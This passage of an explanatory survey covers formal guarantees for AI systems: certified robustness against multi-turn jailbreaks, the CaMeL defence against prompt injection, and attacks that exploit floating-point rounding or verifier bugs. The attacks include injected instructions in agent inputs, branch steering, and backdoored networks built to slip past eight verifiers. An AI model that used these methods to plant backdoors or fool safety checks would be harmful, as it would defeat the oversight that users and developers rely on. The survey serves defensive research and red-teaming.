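| GPT-4o, 10 turns | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5 turns | 51% | 85% | 74% |
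| Llama 2 7B, 5 turns | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 turns | 2% | 30% | 22% |

The figures are better read as estimates than as certificates, because the multiplication is valid only if its inputs are true worst cases. A cluster's safety has to hold at every point in the cluster and for every message the attacker may send. Liu, Chong and colleagues estimate it from 100 samples per cluster, and random samples seldom find a worst case. They also built the clusters from 500 safe conversations and acknowledge that an attacker may steer the model outside the range those conversations covered.

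Crescendo falls outside the guarantee because its messages differ from the reference by far more than five characters. Liu, Chong and colleagues point out that measured safety under Crescendo never fell below the limit, and they take this as a sign that the limit may apply more widely. A stronger attack of the same kind might well push safety below it. They themselves cite success rates of 96% to 98% for X-Teaming against leading models, which would leave at most 4% of those attempts safe.

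### Proving a property of the surrounding system

Another approach is to accept that attackers can fool the model and limit what a fooled model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this for prompt injection with a system called CaMeL. Its guarantee applies to the program that runs the agent and doesn't require the model to be robust.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a caterer's e-mail address in some meeting notes and send the lunch order to it. An ordinary agent would read the notes before deciding what to do. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

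1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, extract the caterer's address, open the lunch order, send it to that address.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the notes to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter stores the answer as a value with tags attached. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it.
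4. Before sending the e-mail, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might, for example, allow the lunch order to go only to people with permission to read it.

If someone has hidden "delete all the user's files" in the notes, the quarantined model may well follow the instruction and return nonsense instead of an address. But the program has no step that deletes files, and the quarantined model can't add one. A subtler attacker might replace the caterer's address with their own. The program would then send the order to the attacker unless the policy check blocked it.

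Separating the planner from untrusted text therefore protects the agent's control flow (its sequence of actions), and the tags protect the data that passes through those actions. Simon Willison proposed the separation in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags. Both protections hold even if the quarantined model fails on every attack. Smoothing can't offer the same independence from the model, because its certificates are limited by the underlying model's accuracy on altered inputs.

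*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses data protection as a theorem about a small formal programming language. In one of its examples, the policy allows an e-mail only if the subject and body carry no "untrusted" label. The theorem then implies that nothing in an untrusted document can influence the subject or body of any e-mail the agent sends. The guarantee covers only the values the policy checks, so protecting the recipient's address would require another rule.

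The revised version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper reports that agents with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted injections, compared with 84% without a defence. That seven-point loss is small next to the 35 points a Gemini agent lost with PIGuard. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark.

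### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

An attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the user says "pay the invoice if it's overdue", the program must contain a branch that pays. An attacker who can edit the invoice can trigger the payment by changing the due date. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a violation, because the user's request allowed for both outcomes.

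False information can also reach the user. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the quarantined model writes it, and an attacker who controls the page can make the summary misleading. A guarantee about actions doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't change any step in the program.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also objects that CaMeL trusts the user's own prompt, so it offers no protection if the user pastes in a message with hidden instructions or attempts a jailbreak. The paper recommends screening prompts and checking the agent's output. It also criticises the use of Python, even in restricted form, because features such as exceptions make it hard to work out in advance where information can flow. A language designed for the purpose, with bounded loops and simple conditions, would allow stronger guarantees.

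Some requests can't have a fixed plan. If a user says "do whatever Anna asks in her latest e-mail", the planner has to choose actions without reading the e-mail that determines them. A developer can have the agent ask the user to approve each action, which depends on an attentive user, or let it plan again after reading the e-mail, which gives up the separation between the planner and the e-mail's content.

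Recent work extends CaMeL to larger systems and stricter rules. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one agent can call another, which gives attackers a new opening because untrusted text could get into the instructions that the first agent writes for the second. The extended system blocks such text from reaching the second agent's planner. Each agent's plan then depends only on trusted information, and the plans join into one plan for the whole system. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that a developer can check a plan before it runs. These rules can forbid unsafe actions or require that something eventually happens, such as the agent sending a confirmation after every payment.

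## Where does a proof stop protecting the deployed system?

A deployed system can fail despite a proof about it. The specification may leave out the harm that matters, or the attacker may do something the specification doesn't cover. The deployed program may compute something different from the network in the proof. The verifier may also have a bug that led it to accept an invalid proof.

### Harm that the specification leaves out

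A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's label stays the same under small changes to the input, but that label may still be wrong. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports results for a network that sorts particle-physics events into two classes. A certifier using exact arithmetic certified 82.88% of 500,000 test events, but only 62.69% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one event in five was certified with the wrong label.

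Testers can measure accuracy separately, but other gaps in a proof are harder to fill. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties, which concern what an input or output means, because they can seldom be written as formulas. For example, nobody can define a picture of a pedestrian by its pixel values, so verifiers use a substitute, such as all pictures whose pixel values are within 8/255 of those in a given picture.

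The workshop's participants also agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. A robot could therefore satisfy a specification written for the laboratory and still cause serious harm in the home. The proof would not reveal this, because the verifier takes the specification as given.

### Attacks outside the covered region

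In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certify MNIST images against changes of up to 0.3 in Euclidean distance, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. That covers changing all 784 pixels by about 2.7/255 each, but not turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of size 1. If that one pixel changes the label, the certificate is still correct, but it hasn't protected the user from the error.

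Attackers can also have access that the specification ignores. Most robustness proofs cover an attacker who alters the input to a network that an honest developer trained. A company that downloads a network from a stranger may face an attacker who chose the weights. Such an attacker can exploit the difference between the arithmetic the proof assumes and the arithmetic the computer performs.

### Rounding errors that undo a proof

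Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't store 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. The same calculation gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first.

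Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a proof false for an ordinary network whose weights the attacker can't change. They attacked MIPVerify, the exact verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. The attack adjusts a picture's brightness until MIPVerify can only just verify that the network is robust on it. It then uses MIPVerify to find the allowed version of the picture on which the correct label wins by the smallest margin. Finally, it makes random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels. Rounding errors make the scores fluctuate, and a fluctuation larger than this tiny margin can change the label. Jia and Rinard found such pictures for each of five standard ways of computing the same network, though each needed its own search.

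Such pictures must lie almost exactly at the limit of what is provable. An attacker who chooses the network's weights has much more freedom. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden backdoor that MIPVerify missed because of rounding errors in its optimiser.

### Networks that recognise the computer they run on

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built backdoors that don't depend on errors in the verifier's calculations. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if those bounds also hold for every result that the deployed program might produce.

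One experiment added a "detector" neuron to a small MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The neuron sums a fixed list of numbers, and the result determines whether the network gives normal or wrong labels. One detector calculates $\omega+1-\omega$, where $\omega$ is so large that adding 1 changes it in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. The network with this detector labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A second network did the reverse.

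Three more networks, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, respond to the order of addition, which varies between processors and software libraries. Order3's detector calculates

$$\underbrace{1+1+\dots+1}_{512}+\omega-\omega.$$

Evaluated from left to right, this gives 512. If the computer starts with $\omega$ instead, rounding discards each 1 as it is added, so the result is 0 and the backdoor opens.

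Szász and colleagues ran the three networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two types of processor, and batches of one or ten images. Order1's backdoor activated in five environments, Order2's in one and Order3's in none. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, Order1's accuracy was 98.11% in batches of ten and 0.11% on single images. A company that tested this network in batches of ten and deployed it on single images would not have noticed the backdoor before release.

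They then gave the networks to eight verifiers. In the table, "caught" means the verifier certified none of 100 test pictures. The last column shows results for Zombori and colleagues' earlier backdoor.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Earlier backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught (64-bit only) |
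| DeepPoly, DeepZ | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| RefinePoly | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Solver error |

Every verifier missed the precision backdoor and Order3. Verifiers that account for rounding widen their bounds whenever an operation isn't exact. But Order3's sum needs no rounding when calculated from left to right, so both bounds are exactly 512 and exclude the 0 that another order would give. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen with interval bounds whenever the computer may add in any order, and that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't prevent it. They attribute the successes on Order2 to luck.

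The attacker has to supply the weights and know something about the user's computer, so the result matters most for networks from untrusted sources. Order3 is also a strict test, since its backdoor was never triggered in practice. The precision backdoor is harder to dismiss because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common.

A developer can close the gap by fixing the precision and order of every operation and using the same precision and order in the proof. Interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. However, *TAO* (2025) notes that forcing computers to give repeatable results slows them considerably and takes considerable engineering effort. It instead proposes checking a deployed calculation one operation at a time and accepting any result within a set tolerance. This can show that a provider ran roughly the promised calculation, but a tolerance wide enough to allow ordinary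 rounding differences might also accept either answer from a detector neuron.

### Verifying the program itself

Another response is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) translates networks into C code and runs eight general-purpose software verifiers on them, which model floating-point arithmetic.

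One of their examples is the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which networks often use in place of sigmoid (S-shaped) functions that take more computation. With real numbers it never decreases. In 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when $x$ rises from 15 to about 15.000003, so a proof that relies on the function never decreasing may not hold for the program.

The test set has 912 problems with known answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the verifiers were right on 11% of problems on average, wrong on 3% and undecided on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 and gave no wrong answers. The average verifier solved 42% of problems about a single layer, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled problems about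 a network with 138 million parameters, but it used real-number arithmetic. For now, developers can seldom verify a network of useful size with a realistic model of its arithmetic.

### Faults in the verifier

Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, also ran its older versions on the same problems. One version gave 295 wrong answers because of a bug in one of its algorithms. Nobody had noticed the bug until an earlier edition of the test set came out.

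Tobler and colleagues found errors with worse consequences in a published robustness certifier by Leino and colleagues. This type of certifier calculates a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how fast the winning label's lead over another label can shrink as the input changes. It certifies a picture if

$$\text{lead} > L\,\epsilon$$

for every other label. With a lead of 2, $L=5$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label is safe. The check is fast, but if $L$ is too small the certificate is worthless.

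A bug made the program underestimate $L$ for networks with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true $L$ about the same. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of MNIST test images were correctly labelled and robust to changes of size 1.58. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images. A second bug certified any input for which all the labels had equal scores, however large the allowed change.

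They responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks code against a mathematical specification. Dafny confirmed that whenever the program returns "certified", the label can't change within the stated distance. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. On an MNIST network it certified 95.74% of the test pictures, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified certifier. The networks had up to 1,664 hidden neurons. Calculating $L$ took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, and certifying each picture then took about 8 milliseconds.

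Tobler and colleagues could verify their verifier's code because its method is simple. They consider this impractical for many more complex verifiers. They also acknowledge a gap in their proof, because its specification describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers.

Murray, who helped write the certifier, later attacked it through that gap. On the three ordinary networks from the original tests, rounding caused certificates to fail, but only for changes smaller than about two millionths. At the usual distances, an attack on the certified test images found no failures.

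Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. With real numbers the two changes almost cancel and $L$ stays the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network still labelled 98.33% of test pictures correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000. The attack broke 24 of those certificates. On an altered CIFAR-10 network, it broke 370, or 7.9% of those issued.

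Murray's new certifier requires the lead to exceed $L\epsilon$ plus an upper bound on the rounding error anywhere in the region. It rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. Allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks. On the sixth, for CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, but using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 33.0%. Calculating $L$ for CIFAR-10 took 20 seconds.

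A proof assistant checked the theory behind Murray's certifier, but the program itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Unlike the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, whose code is verified, it accounts for rounding in the network. Nobody has yet built a certifier that has verified code and also accounts for rounding, though Murray names a verified version as future work.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

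Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

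The best argument from proponents of formal verification is that testing can't provide the assurance society expects where a single failure could be catastrophic. Tests cover a limited number of situations, and a capable system may meet new ones or create them. A proof can cover every situation in the world model. The framework also allows guarantees that limit the probability of harm without promising certainty.

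In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but only weak ones about the physical world. The threats that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model accurately enough for such proofs. Proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless, for example, would require a reliable model of everything it might do in the body, as well as precise data on starting conditions that are often impossible to measure. Dickson doubts that advances in AI will solve these problems before the dangers arrive.

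A simple inequality shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most $\delta$ if the world model and specification are adequate, and let $\eta$ be the probability that they are not. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta+\eta.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is 1%, the total limit is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. Dickson argues that $\eta$ is large for the cases that matter, and the proof provides no estimate of it.

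Supporters of the framework can answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can overstate the danger where knowledge is poor, so the proof errs on the side of caution. A developer could also prove a narrower property, such as that a machine for making DNA never produces a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, rather than that it will never cause an epidemic. That is achievable, but it reopens the specification gap, because the list leaves out any pathogen nobody has identified yet.

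Recent work gives each side some support. CaMeL shows what is possible when engineers control the whole environment and so can describe its program, tools and data permissions exactly. The backdoors that Szász and colleagues built support Dickson's view, because the model was wrong about computer arithmetic, which is well understood, and an attacker could exploit the error. Murray's certifier gives more support to Dalrymple and colleagues, because once researchers had identified the missing part of the model, they could include it with modest overhead on most networks.

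*Science of Safe AI* draws a similar distinction between domains. Engineers of aircraft and robots have long defined sets of safe states and shown that a system stays within them under normal conditions. In medicine, however, each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data. The framework therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings. Dickson's objection seems stronger for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has proposed a usable mathematical definition of most of the harm such an assistant could do.

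### Attacking a system after the proof

A red team can test a proof's assumptions. Murray's attacks did this by searching inside the region certified as safe. If even one attack there succeeds against the deployed program, there is an error in the model of the computation or in the verifier. The bugs in the earlier certifier were found in much the same way.

Each gap calls for a different search:

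- To test the specification, the red team looks for outcomes that satisfy it and are still harmful, such as a certified wrong label.
- To test the choice of region, it looks for the least noticeable change that lies outside and still succeeds, such as one white pixel.
- To test the computation, it attacks the finished program with the same hardware, software and batch size that users will have.
- To test the verifier, it submits networks with known weaknesses, as the SoundnessBench problems do.

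A proof also helps a red team decide where to look. A team testing CaMeL would gain little from trying to make the quarantined model add a step to the plan, unless it is looking for a bug in the interpreter. Its time is better spent on attacks that CaMeL does not prevent, such as branch steering.

Red-teaming can miss the same faults as a proof. None of Szász and colleagues' eight environments triggered Order3's backdoor, so a red team that only ran the network in them would have missed it. A red team that also inspected the weights might have noticed a neuron that adds an enormous number and then subtracts it.
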